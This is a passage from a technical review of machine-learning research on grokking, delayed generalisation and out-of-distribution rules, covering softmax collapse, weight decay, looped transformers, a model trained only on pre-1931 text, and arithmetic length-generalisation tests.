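With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, this gives about 4,600. Halving the weight decay doubles the time, while doubling the starting weights adds only about 700. The transition is short compared with the wait before it, which explains why held-out accuracy can jump suddenly.

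Lyu and colleagues illustrated the theory by training a model on 5% of the entries in a 97 × 97 multiplication table. The model fitted those entries in about 10 steps, but its loss on the others dropped only after about a million. The early bias fills every missing entry with 0. The late bias favours a low nuclear norm, which recovers the table here, just as it filled in Raul's missing language in the example about new facts.

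Longer training helps only if the late bias suits the task. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task that suited the early bias and trained a network on 32 examples. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but after much longer training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. They call this *misgrokking*.

Without weight decay, their network for addition modulo 97 still eventually generalised perfectly, but without the sharp transition. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads away from it, with weight decay triggering or speeding up the change. In these accounts, weight decay explains the timing and sharpness of grokking better than it explains why grokking happens at all.

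### When rounding errors stop learning

Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking in their modular-addition networks without some form of regularisation, which is puzzling if grokking doesn't need weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces such failures to grok to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Prieto and colleagues found that, once a network has fitted its training data, gradient updates come to mostly scale up its scores without changing its answers. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. With two possible answers, softmax therefore gives the right one a probability of exactly 1 once its score leads by about 16. The computed loss on that example is then zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the right answer's score. The researchers call this *softmax collapse*.

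In these experiments, held-out accuracy stopped improving when softmax collapse began. Calculating softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse and let accuracy improve for longer. With small training sets, the collapse came before held-out accuracy had improved, so the networks appeared unable to generalise without weight decay.

"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" tests two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponentials in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. For scores of 20 and −20, softmax makes the first answer about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as probable as the second, while StableMax makes it only 441 times as probable. With StableMax, networks grokked without any regularisation, and their weights grew substantially. However, StableMax also changes the loss, which leaves a larger gradient after the network has fitted its training data. The second remedy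 keeps the loss the same and removes the part of each gradient that only scales the scores. Networks trained this way generalised without the usual long delay. Much of that delay therefore seems to come from training that only makes the network more confident in answers it already gets right.

Grokking also depends on how the data represent the numbers. The standard method gives each number its own input, which makes memorising easy. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by 14 random binary digits, training and test accuracy rose together. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, induced grokking by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. They also found grokking in linear regression, so no theory specific to neural networks can explain every case.

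### How long the delay lasts

For training with weight decay, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula for the delay. Let V_mem be the sum of the squared weights when the network has just memorised its data, and V_post the sum after grokking. Up to a constant factor,

delay ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post),

where γ is the rate at which the weights shrink. For SGD, γ is the step size times the weight decay, and for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, it is at least that. In their experiments the ratio of the two sums ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With a measured γ of 0.00141 per step, the formula gives about 1,400 steps for the lowest ratio and 2,400 for the highest.

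Across 293 training runs, the delay before generalisation closely followed the predicted inverse proportionality, which accounted for 97% of its variation with weight decay and 92% of its variation with step size. Predictions made at the moment of memorisation were off by 35% on average, so the formula gives a useful but imprecise estimate of when a network will generalise. The optimiser also mattered, as SGD never produced grokking at settings where AdamW reliably did.

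Truong and colleagues also prove that, in training with weight decay, generalisation can be delayed only if the memorising solution has larger weights than the generalising one. Their 15 runs on sparse parity, where the network has to determine whether a few particular digits in a binary string contain an odd number of 1s, are consistent with this, since the weights were larger at the end than at memorisation and no run had a delay. Prieto and colleagues observed grokking on sparse parity with growing weights, but they used no weight decay, so the theorem doesn't apply to their runs. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it is unclear whether the size of the weights causes the delay or only changes along with it.

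A network must be large enough to memorise its training data before it can grok. Half of the division table contains 4,656 answers of about 6.6 bits each, or about 31,000 bits in total. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the low estimate in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, about 38,000 parameters could store them. The transformer of Power and colleagues had about 400,000, so it could have stored every training answer without finding a rule. The language models in the capacity experiments, by contrast, generalised when they had too much text to memorise.

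Grokking doesn't require attention either, since Kumar, Lyu and Prieto all produced it in networks without attention. But attention can still affect how much data a network needs to generalise. Power and colleagues found that networks tended to need less data for operations whose result doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, such as x + y, than for closely related ones such as x − y. They suggest that transformers learn order-independent operations easily because a transformer can ignore the positions of its inputs.

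### What still drives the network

Nanda and colleagues point out that cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, although people sometimes describe grokking as generalisation after it has. No finite scores give the right answer a probability of exactly 1, so a network with perfect accuracy still has a gradient, however small. Softmax collapse is good evidence that this gradient matters, since generalisation stopped when rounding removed much of it. Prieto and colleagues confirmed this by deliberately setting the gradients for the correct answers to zero, which stopped generalisation in much the same way.

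A gradient can remain without rewarding the general rule. In the example with a critical size of 1,600 pairs, networks that fail on new pairs have exactly the same training loss as networks that succeed. The difference comes from weight decay, which penalises large weights. With enough training pairs, the general rule reaches that loss with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. This is similar to the indirect incentive from limited capacity, except that developers added the penalty deliberately. Some other kinds of regularisation can replace weight decay. Nanda and colleagues also saw grokking with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, but not with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

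Without weight decay, the remaining gradient still changes the network's weights, and the optimiser's implicit bias and the network's design influence which solution it reaches. Neither necessarily favours the right rule, as misgrokking shows for the optimiser's bias late in training. Weight decay doesn't guarantee generalisation either, because on a small enough dataset it favours memorising, as happens in ungrokking.

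Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, drawing new random sums at every step. Training and held-out loss fell together, because the network almost never saw the same sum twice. When they limited training to 700 sums, the network grokked, meaning it generalised long after fitting its training data. Pretraining a language model on mostly fresh text is closer to the first setup, although passages that recur many times could still behave like a small fixed dataset.

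Uncertainty in text also limits how far a model can lower its loss by becoming more confident, since the loss is lowest when its probabilities match the actual frequencies. The scaling that delays learning in modular addition can therefore go on indefinitely only where the training text always continues the same way.

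## Whether grokked rules hold outside the training distribution

Most grokking experiments test only in-distribution generalisation, because the held-out pairs are chosen at random from the table. In Power and colleagues' division table, each number was the dividend in about 48 training equations and about 48 held-out ones. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) proves that a random split of a large modular-addition table very probably leaves both training and held-out pairs in every row, in every column and for every answer. With such a split, every number in the test also appears in training.

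### Holding out more than random pairs

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) shows that a random split can be easy to pass. Adding column by column takes only 200 local rules, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry. A program that collected these rules from a random 80% of all two-digit sums got all of the other 20% right. It got none right when the split instead held out sums with sustained carrying.

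Shintani then trained a small GPT on all 10,000 two-digit sums, so that the training data covered every local rule. The model answered 92% of them correctly, but fewer than 0.1% when the same numbers had an extra leading zero, as in 049+007. Adding the padded sums to the training data raised accuracy on them to 44%, but the model still failed on real three-digit sums. Further tests suggested that such models treat the hundreds digit of an answer as a sign that the tens produced a carry, which was its only role in training.

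*Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) studied networks trained on a modular-addition table for ten numbers, with up to three whole rows missing. For a stated class of possible rules, Ootani calculated the best accuracy that the remaining data could support on 30 held-out sums. The limit was 100% with no missing rows, 71% with one, 43% with two and 14% with three. None of the 144 networks significantly exceeded its limit, although the largest had 50 million parameters.

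### Comparing and composing facts

A network can also learn every fact it needs and still fail to apply a rule to some of them. In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Wang, Yue and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from two facts. The training data included all the facts but left out every conclusion from a small reserved group of them, and these conclusions formed the OOD test.

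One task was composition, such as inferring that Barack's wife was born in 1964 from the facts that his wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964. The other was comparison, such as inferring that a 78-year-old is younger than an 82-year-old. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

Training accuracy on the composition task passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when accuracy on new conclusions from ordinary facts was at most 9.2%. Accuracy on the new conclusions became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, but accuracy on conclusions from reserved facts was still zero after 2 million steps. The models also grokked the comparison task, where they answered correctly for reserved facts as well.

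To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues converted the network's internal states into token predictions and swapped states between inputs to see which ones changed the answer. They found that the network combines facts in sequence, with the lower layers looking up Barack's wife and the upper layers then looking up Michelle's birth year. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own parameters, so the upper layers can use a fact only if they store their own copy. Training rewards storing that copy only for facts that serve as the second step of some training conclusion, which reserved facts never do. On the OOD test, the network identified the intermediate person correctly, but its upper layers had no stored birth year to look up.

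Comparison doesn't need a second copy of the facts, because the lower layers look up both ages in parallel and the upper layers compare them. The network stores reserved facts in the same layers as ordinary ones, so the rule works for them as well. In both tasks, the loss rewarded a general rule only as far as the network needed it to predict the training conclusions. Whether the rule also worked beyond those conclusions depended on where the network stored its facts.

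This account may also explain why the models grokked. In the composition task, the training data had 40,000 facts, of which 38,000 were ordinary, and 7.2 conclusions for every ordinary fact. Memorising everything means storing about 314,000 items, while the general solution needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. With 18 conclusions per fact, accuracy on new conclusions reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities at the same ratio did not change the relative speed of generalisation. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the distribution of the data matters, not its size. The two are hard to separate in modular addition, because adding pairs also reduces the storage the rule needs relative to memorising.

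A harder version of the comparison task left the reserved entities' values out of training. For these entities, the model was trained on only some comparisons with ordinary entities, then tested on comparing reserved entities with each other. It was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and had inferred most of the missing values.

### Using the same layers twice

If composition fails because the model lacks a second copy of the facts, it should succeed when both steps use the same parameters. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the first four layers and the last four identical parameters. The model then learned to compose reserved facts, though much later than ordinary ones.

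In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) extended the idea by running one block of four layers several times. With a single pass, OOD accuracy stayed at zero. With two passes, the model learned to compose reserved facts in about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes in about 2,000. The looped model first memorised the training data, then learned to draw new conclusions from ordinary facts, and finally from reserved facts. An ordinary eight-layer transformer that used as much computation as the two-pass model never reached the last stage. The training data and loss function were the same, so the architecture determined whether the rule extended to reserved facts.

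Looping also helped with longer chains. Of the models trained on chains of up to 12 facts, one trained with eight passes could solve chains of up to 19, and one trained with six could solve chains of up to 14. Both needed more passes than they had used in training. Too many passes made the models less confident and eventually wrong, which limited how far they could extrapolate.

### Facts learned after grokking

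A network that has learned to combine facts should be able to do so with facts it learns later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* by fine-tuning transformers with shared parameters on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts and the conclusions that followed from the old ones. The models could use a new fact as the first step of a conclusion almost immediately. When the new fact was the second step, they found the correct intermediate entity but failed to reach the conclusion. This may be because the first lookup starts from a token in the prompt and the second from the network's own intermediate result, while fine-tuning on single facts trains only lookups from tokens.

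The same experiments give reason to doubt that grokking produces a special kind of solution. With ordinary training, the model took about a million steps to learn to compose reserved facts. When the researchers also trained it on conclusions that used those facts in both positions, it reached the same internal procedure within 300,000 steps and handled new facts equally well. They conclude that grokking gradually connects rarely used facts to a procedure the network already has.

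Accuracy can rise late without the network using this procedure. In another run, the added conclusions used reserved facts only as the second step. Accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the middle entity did not appear in the intermediate layers. That model could memorise new facts but not combine them with old ones. He, Zhang and colleagues tried only a few such variations, and their results cover only transformers with shared parameters.

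Grokked features can still be more useful than memorised ones. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) froze networks trained on modular addition and fitted a linear classifier to their features to predict a − b instead. Late in training, features from grokked networks gave consistently better results than features from networks that had not grokked. The classifier was trained on examples of subtraction, so this shows that the features help with learning a related task, not that the network can subtract without further training.

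### Unseen tasks from a family

In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on tasks of the form z = ax + by modulo 29. Each of the 841 choices of a and b defines a task. A training sequence contained up to 32 examples of one task, and the model had to infer the rule from them without seeing a or b. The test used tasks absent from training.

With few training tasks, the models recognised tasks they had memorised. They began to solve unseen tasks when training included about 256 tasks. Their accuracy on the training tasks fell as this happened, which suggests that they had switched to another method. The researchers propose that the model rescales earlier examples and adds them up to match the new question. Suppose the hidden rule is z = 3x + 5y modulo 29, and the prompt shows that (1, 2) gives 13 and (2, 1) gives 11. The new input (4, 5) is twice (1, 2) plus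 (2, 1), so the model can compute the answer as 2 × 13 + 11 = 37, or 8 modulo 29, without working out the coefficients 3 and 5.

The models' errors fit this explanation. After one example, they answered correctly on inputs that were multiples of it. With more examples, a four-layer model learned to combine them, while a two-layer model mostly just rescaled them.

Six-layer models trained on 256 tasks learned to solve unseen tasks, but this ability faded with further training, so the researchers had to stop early to keep it. They attribute the loss to the larger network having enough capacity to go back to memorising. With 512 tasks the ability lasted, which fits the regression experiments, where more varied tasks also favoured the general method.

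The unseen tasks are only moderately far from the training distribution. The values of a and b form a table of tasks, and the model has to fill in the entries left out of training, much as Power and colleagues' networks filled in missing equations. The researchers had to choose training tasks in a regular pattern and include every task equally in each batch, because models trained on randomly chosen tasks tended to learn nothing.

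### Training data that fit two rules

All these tests rely on there being one right answer outside the training data. Another experiment avoided this by training networks on data that fitted two rules equally well. Each rule was a group operation, which combines two elements of a set into a third, as modular addition does. The researchers matched the elements of two groups so that the operations agreed on at least half of all pairs, then trained the networks only on the pairs where they agreed. The two rules gave different answers on all the remaining pairs.

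One operation was composition in S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The alternative combined the 60 even rearrangements with an independent on/off switch. The operations agreed on 7,920 of the 14,400 pairs. The researchers trained 100 small networks that differed only in their starting weights. About 4% followed S5 everywhere, about 6% followed the alternative, and about 90% followed neither outside the training data.

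A larger run used 10,000 networks and the corresponding groups with 24 elements. Of these networks, 6.5% adopted S4 (the rearrangements of four objects), 0.5% adopted the alternative, and 93% adopted neither. For another pair of groups, the networks adopted only the operation in which order does not matter.

Generalising within the training distribution was much easier. When the researchers trained networks on a random 60% of the pairs on which the operations agreed, the networks always predicted the other 40% perfectly. A network can therefore grok the part of the table where the operations agree and still follow neither elsewhere.

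The researchers measured the complexity of each finished network by the size of its weights and by its local learning coefficient, which is low when many nearby parameter settings fit almost as well. Networks that adopted S4 tended to have smaller weights, a lower coefficient and a lower training loss. Those that adopted the alternative tended to have a higher coefficient and loss, though both were still below what was typical for networks that adopted neither rule. This fits a bias towards simple solutions, but many networks with a low coefficient and a low loss followed neither rule. The coefficient was also strongly correlated with the final training loss, so the experiment cannot separate a bias towards simplicity from the effect of small differences in loss. The researchers also found no measure of the groups themselves that consistently predicted which one the networks would adopt more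 often.

The rule a network would end up with became stable well before it was visible in the network's answers. The researchers found this by slightly disturbing the weights at different points in training and checking whether the network still learned the same rule. Even among networks that had mastered S5, 7% partly lost the rule when trained further on only the pairs where the operations agreed, though their training accuracy stayed perfect.

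### Delayed generalisation in language models

Grokking is hard to define in pretraining because there is no fixed table of examples to divide into training and held-out parts. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model that saw most of its text about once. They counted a training text as memorised from the point where its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

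Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal of text. The rise came later for mathematics and code than for other subjects. The researchers then matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions. Each group's training loss levelled off before the model began to answer the matching questions correctly, and the delay was longer for texts whose loss levelled off later. They call this local grokking, because different groups of data grok at different times.

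The evidence for a sudden jump is weaker than it looks. The researchers grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently correct, so each group's accuracy had to rise around that checkpoint. They also use "memorised" in an unusual way. They acknowledge that the loss on a text can level off before the model has seen that text, in which case the low loss is itself a form of generalisation.

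OLMoE processes each text with only some of its subnetworks, called experts. Li, Fan and Zhou found that the choice of experts became more similar across texts after the loss had levelled off. This similarity correlated with benchmark accuracy at above 0.92 in absolute value, while training loss did not correlate consistently with accuracy. But these correlations are easy to overestimate because they are based on ten checkpoints at most.

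Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this study had no validation split and that its fine-tuning may have affected the results. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested whether the models preferred a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. For each pair of sentences, they identified the phrase that made one sentence grammatical and the other not, such as "this sketch" rather than "this sketches". They then compared the models' results on pairs whose phrase appeared word for word in the training text with their results on pairs whose phrase did not.

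In five areas of grammar, their main model reached 80% accuracy on exposed phrases 100 to 900 steps before it reached 80% on unexposed ones. Random divisions of the same sentences rarely produced such long delays. In a sixth area there was no delay. The researchers had selected these areas from 67, partly because the model eventually reached 80% on unexposed phrases in them, so the results do not show how often grammatical rules fail to generalise.

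The delay may partly reflect word frequency, because phrases that appear in web text probably contain more common words, and random divisions do not control for that. A phrase also counted as exposed if it appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, even after accuracy had risen. As Muckatira and colleagues point out, an unexposed phrase still follows a grammatical rule that appeared in other training sentences. Both language-model studies therefore provide evidence about when generalisation happens, but very little about whether rules hold outside the training distribution.

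### How far small-model results extend

Some results from small networks survive a large increase in size. Ootani repeated experiments on ten-number addition tables with networks of 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters. In some tables, a symbol could stand for one number as the first input and another number as the second. Others varied the strength of weight decay. The figures show how many of 12 networks grokked:

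| Condition | 12,000 parameters | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five symbols change meaning with position | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Nine symbols change meaning with position | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary addition, weight decay 0.01 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Ordinary addition, weight decay 0.1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Conflicting meanings delayed or prevented grokking at every size, and the effect was worse in larger networks. Neither lower learning rates nor three times as much training solved this for the largest network. Weak weight decay also became less effective as size increased, though those networks may have just needed more time. An earlier finding that strong weight decay hurts did not replicate after a change in the training procedure, even in the smallest networks. An effect may therefore keep its direction in a larger network but change in strength, and some effects are specific to one set-up.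 Even the largest network was trained only on a table of 100 sums, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of more varied data.

Wang and colleagues likewise found that transformers with up to 36 layers never composed reserved facts. They cite earlier work in which language models had often learned two facts but failed to combine them, and larger models did not close the gap, as one would expect if size alone does not create the missing copies. Real text, however, uses many facts in several kinds of statement, so training on it directly rewards storing those facts where later steps can use them. A language model can also write down intermediate results. Once it has written "Michelle", it can look up her birth year from that token, so the failure on composition applies mainly to answers that a model gives without writing out its steps.

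## How pretrained models handle text unlike their training data

In the grokking experiments, researchers chose which cases to leave out of training, but it is hard to find any case that was left out when a model was trained on the web. The web has text on nearly every subject and in nearly every format, so a model that answers a strange prompt well may be recalling a similar page. Searching the training data for the prompt's wording cannot rule this out, because reworded duplicates like those that Spiesberger and colleagues found can raise benchmark scores about as much as exact copies.

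Training a model only on old text avoids much of this difficulty, because anything people invented after the cutoff date is new to the model, even if it is common on the web today.

### A model that stops in 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

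On standard benchmarks, talkie does worse than its twin on average. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and the two models do about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from transcription errors in talkie's training text, because scanning software makes many mistakes on old print. *Introducing talkie* reports that, with the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. When talkie fails on a modern task, transcription errors may therefore be part of the cause, along with the lack of modern text in its training data.

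The size of the corpus may matter too. Morris and colleagues estimate that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, talkie could store about 0.18 bits for each training token, some 90 times as much as a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Most of talkie's training text still would not fit, but limited capacity should push it towards general rules less strongly than it pushes a typical modern model.

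### Learning Python from the prompt

Levine and colleagues tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could write programs in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s. They used HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and compared vintage and modern models of several sizes. Each prompt included randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model had 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

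This measure is generous. A model that solves a problem with probability p in one attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. For p = 1%, that is 63%.

Even so, the vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct solutions were either simple one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. The most interesting one decoded a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet. The prompt included the encoding function, and the model copied it with a minus sign in place of a plus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But a model that copied the example and occasionally changed a symbol at random might also produce this program once in 100 attempts. Comparing how often the model made the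 right change with how often it made equally small wrong ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

Text from before 1931 contains practically no Python, so the training loss gives no direct incentive to write it correctly. A likely source of the ability is learning from context, which the loss rewards whenever an old document follows a pattern of its own. Larger models predict old text better and are also better at writing Python, as we would expect if the loss rewarded this ability indirectly, although a bias that the networks share could produce the same trend.

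### Surprise at later events

In another experiment, Levine and colleagues measured the 13-billion-parameter model's loss, or how poorly it predicts text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. They calculated the loss in bits per byte, which adjusts for the length of the text. It increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

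The increase fits earlier research. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a corpus of old Polish texts, cites evidence that language models do worse on text written after their training period and that making the model larger does not solve this alone. In one study of eight tasks, further pretraining on newer text recovered only part of the lost performance.

Wording affects a model's loss on a text, so a low loss does not mean that the model predicted the event described. *Chronologic* (2026) is a benchmark of how well models represent the past. When it compares the probabilities that models assign to possible answers, talkie's base model does best in every category. Models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than chance on longer answers, because they assign a higher probability to modern phrasing than to authentic period phrasing. When models write their own answers, however, the modern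 model Kimi K3 scores 94.4 on historical knowledge and talkie's chat version scores 22.6. A model that predicts a kind of text well can therefore still answer questions about its contents poorly.

Some later knowledge also leaked into talkie's training data. Library catalogues can misdate books, and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. The team filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks make events of the 1930s and 1940s less surprising to the model, so part of the later increase in surprise may come from the leaks becoming rarer. The leaks matter less for the Python test because the known ones concern history and politics,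 not software.

Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticises the announcement for making claims about prediction without giving researchers the evidence they would need to reproduce the experiment. Levine and colleagues call the work an early attempt. Researchers studying pretraining need to use the base model, because Claude models graded the chat version's answers and took part in conversations used to train it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote its answers as lists.

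### Rediscovering modern physics

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of this kind. A developer would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein published in 1915. Hassabis presented the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

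The same report describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that later helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of its sources without connecting the phenomena.

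The one good answer is weak evidence of discovery. Newton had already proposed that light consists of particles, so text from before 1900 contained similar ideas. The prompts also helped, because Hla knew which phenomena and which thought experiment had turned out to matter. A scientist in 1900 would have had to pick them out from many others.

The failures are weak evidence too, because historical models are small by current standards. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens. The Ranke-4B models, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens. Levine and colleagues planned to release in the summer of 2026 a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, but that September *Chronologic* still tested talkie, which has 13 billion parameters.

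A shortage of text may continue to limit such models. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, argues that there is still too little ready-to-use historical text for very large ones. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model similar in ability to the original ChatGPT. If a model of that size failed the 1911 test, it would be hard to tell whether next-token prediction or the shortage of text caused the failure. Success would be more informative, provided that nobody could find relativity in the training data.

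### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Simulated data avoid both leaks and shortages. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Each sequence listed the planets' positions at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

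The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's laws or only the shapes of orbits. They fine-tuned it on small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A model that had learned Newton's laws should be able to extend such functions to new cases after a few examples. This model often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

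In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They used a search program to find the formula that best matched the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). For a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, the program found the correct law every time.

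The test may be somewhat unfair, because the positions alone do not determine the force on a planet. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass. This is probably not the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas omit the distance, which the positions do determine.

Distance may have been missing because of how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Each token starts with random numbers, so the network has to learn from the data which intervals are neighbours. In the trained model, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token's numbers captured only 86% of the variation. The model's map of space was too rough for it to calculate distances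 reliably.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, so that small errors would not build up over a long prediction. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. To get something closer to Newton's theory, they also had to limit how far back the model could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

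next position = 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt².

A network that sees only the latest positions has to work out the acceleration, and therefore the force per unit of mass, while one that sees a long history can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Both methods predict orbits well, so the loss on orbits barely favours either, but fitting an ellipse doesn't help with a new question about forces. Restricting the context changed which method the network learned.

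Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained on move lists from the board game Othello. The move their transformer rated most likely was legal about 90% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on new tasks in which the answer depended only on the board, and measured how consistent its predictions were across different move lists that led to the same board. It scored 0.703 on a scale where 1 is perfect, no better than the 0.708 of an identical network without pretraining. When another type of network had to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The next-token loss at each point depends only on the prediction of the next move, so a network can achieve a low loss by tracking only the parts of the board that affect that move.

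### Adding longer numbers

The two addition programs that agree on short numbers and differ on long ones have a well-known counterpart in philosophy. Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. That person's past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the normal sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Nothing in the past answers shows which operation the person meant by "plus".

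Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply this argument to language models. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. An answer counted only if every digit was right:

| Model and longest numbers in training | Help given | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
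|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | None | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Numerical features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Numerical features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Digit positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | None | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Numerical features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

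The numerical features gave the model information about the size and digits of each number. The digit positions marked which digits belong in the same column, but not how to add or carry. Supplying these positions alone raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest sums from zero to 34.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from difficulty lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to add them.

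In another test, the researchers gave models an explicit procedure for adding digit by digit and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B's final-answer accuracy fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35 digits. An error rate of about 2.7% per digit would produce almost the same decline, from 87% to 39%, so the errors look more like occasional slips than a different rule for long numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 82% to zero, whereas a constant error rate per digit would have left it at about 25%. Correct answers did not mean that a model had followed the procedure, since only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps.

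Models can also find the right rule and then fail to apply it. Barman and colleagues asked models to turn school word problems into formulas and then use each formula on a second problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the matching problems when the numbers were ordinary, but only 90 when the numbers covered a much wider range.

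These experiments show that pretraining does not guarantee rules that work at any length. The models tested were open ones well behind the frontier, so the results do not establish what the best current models can do. Kripke's argument applies to any finite record of behaviour, including a person's, so it does not count specifically against language models, and no number of correct answers could refute it. The useful evidence for predicting a model's behaviour is where its accuracy falls and which changes to the model move that point.

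### Can compression produce new axioms?

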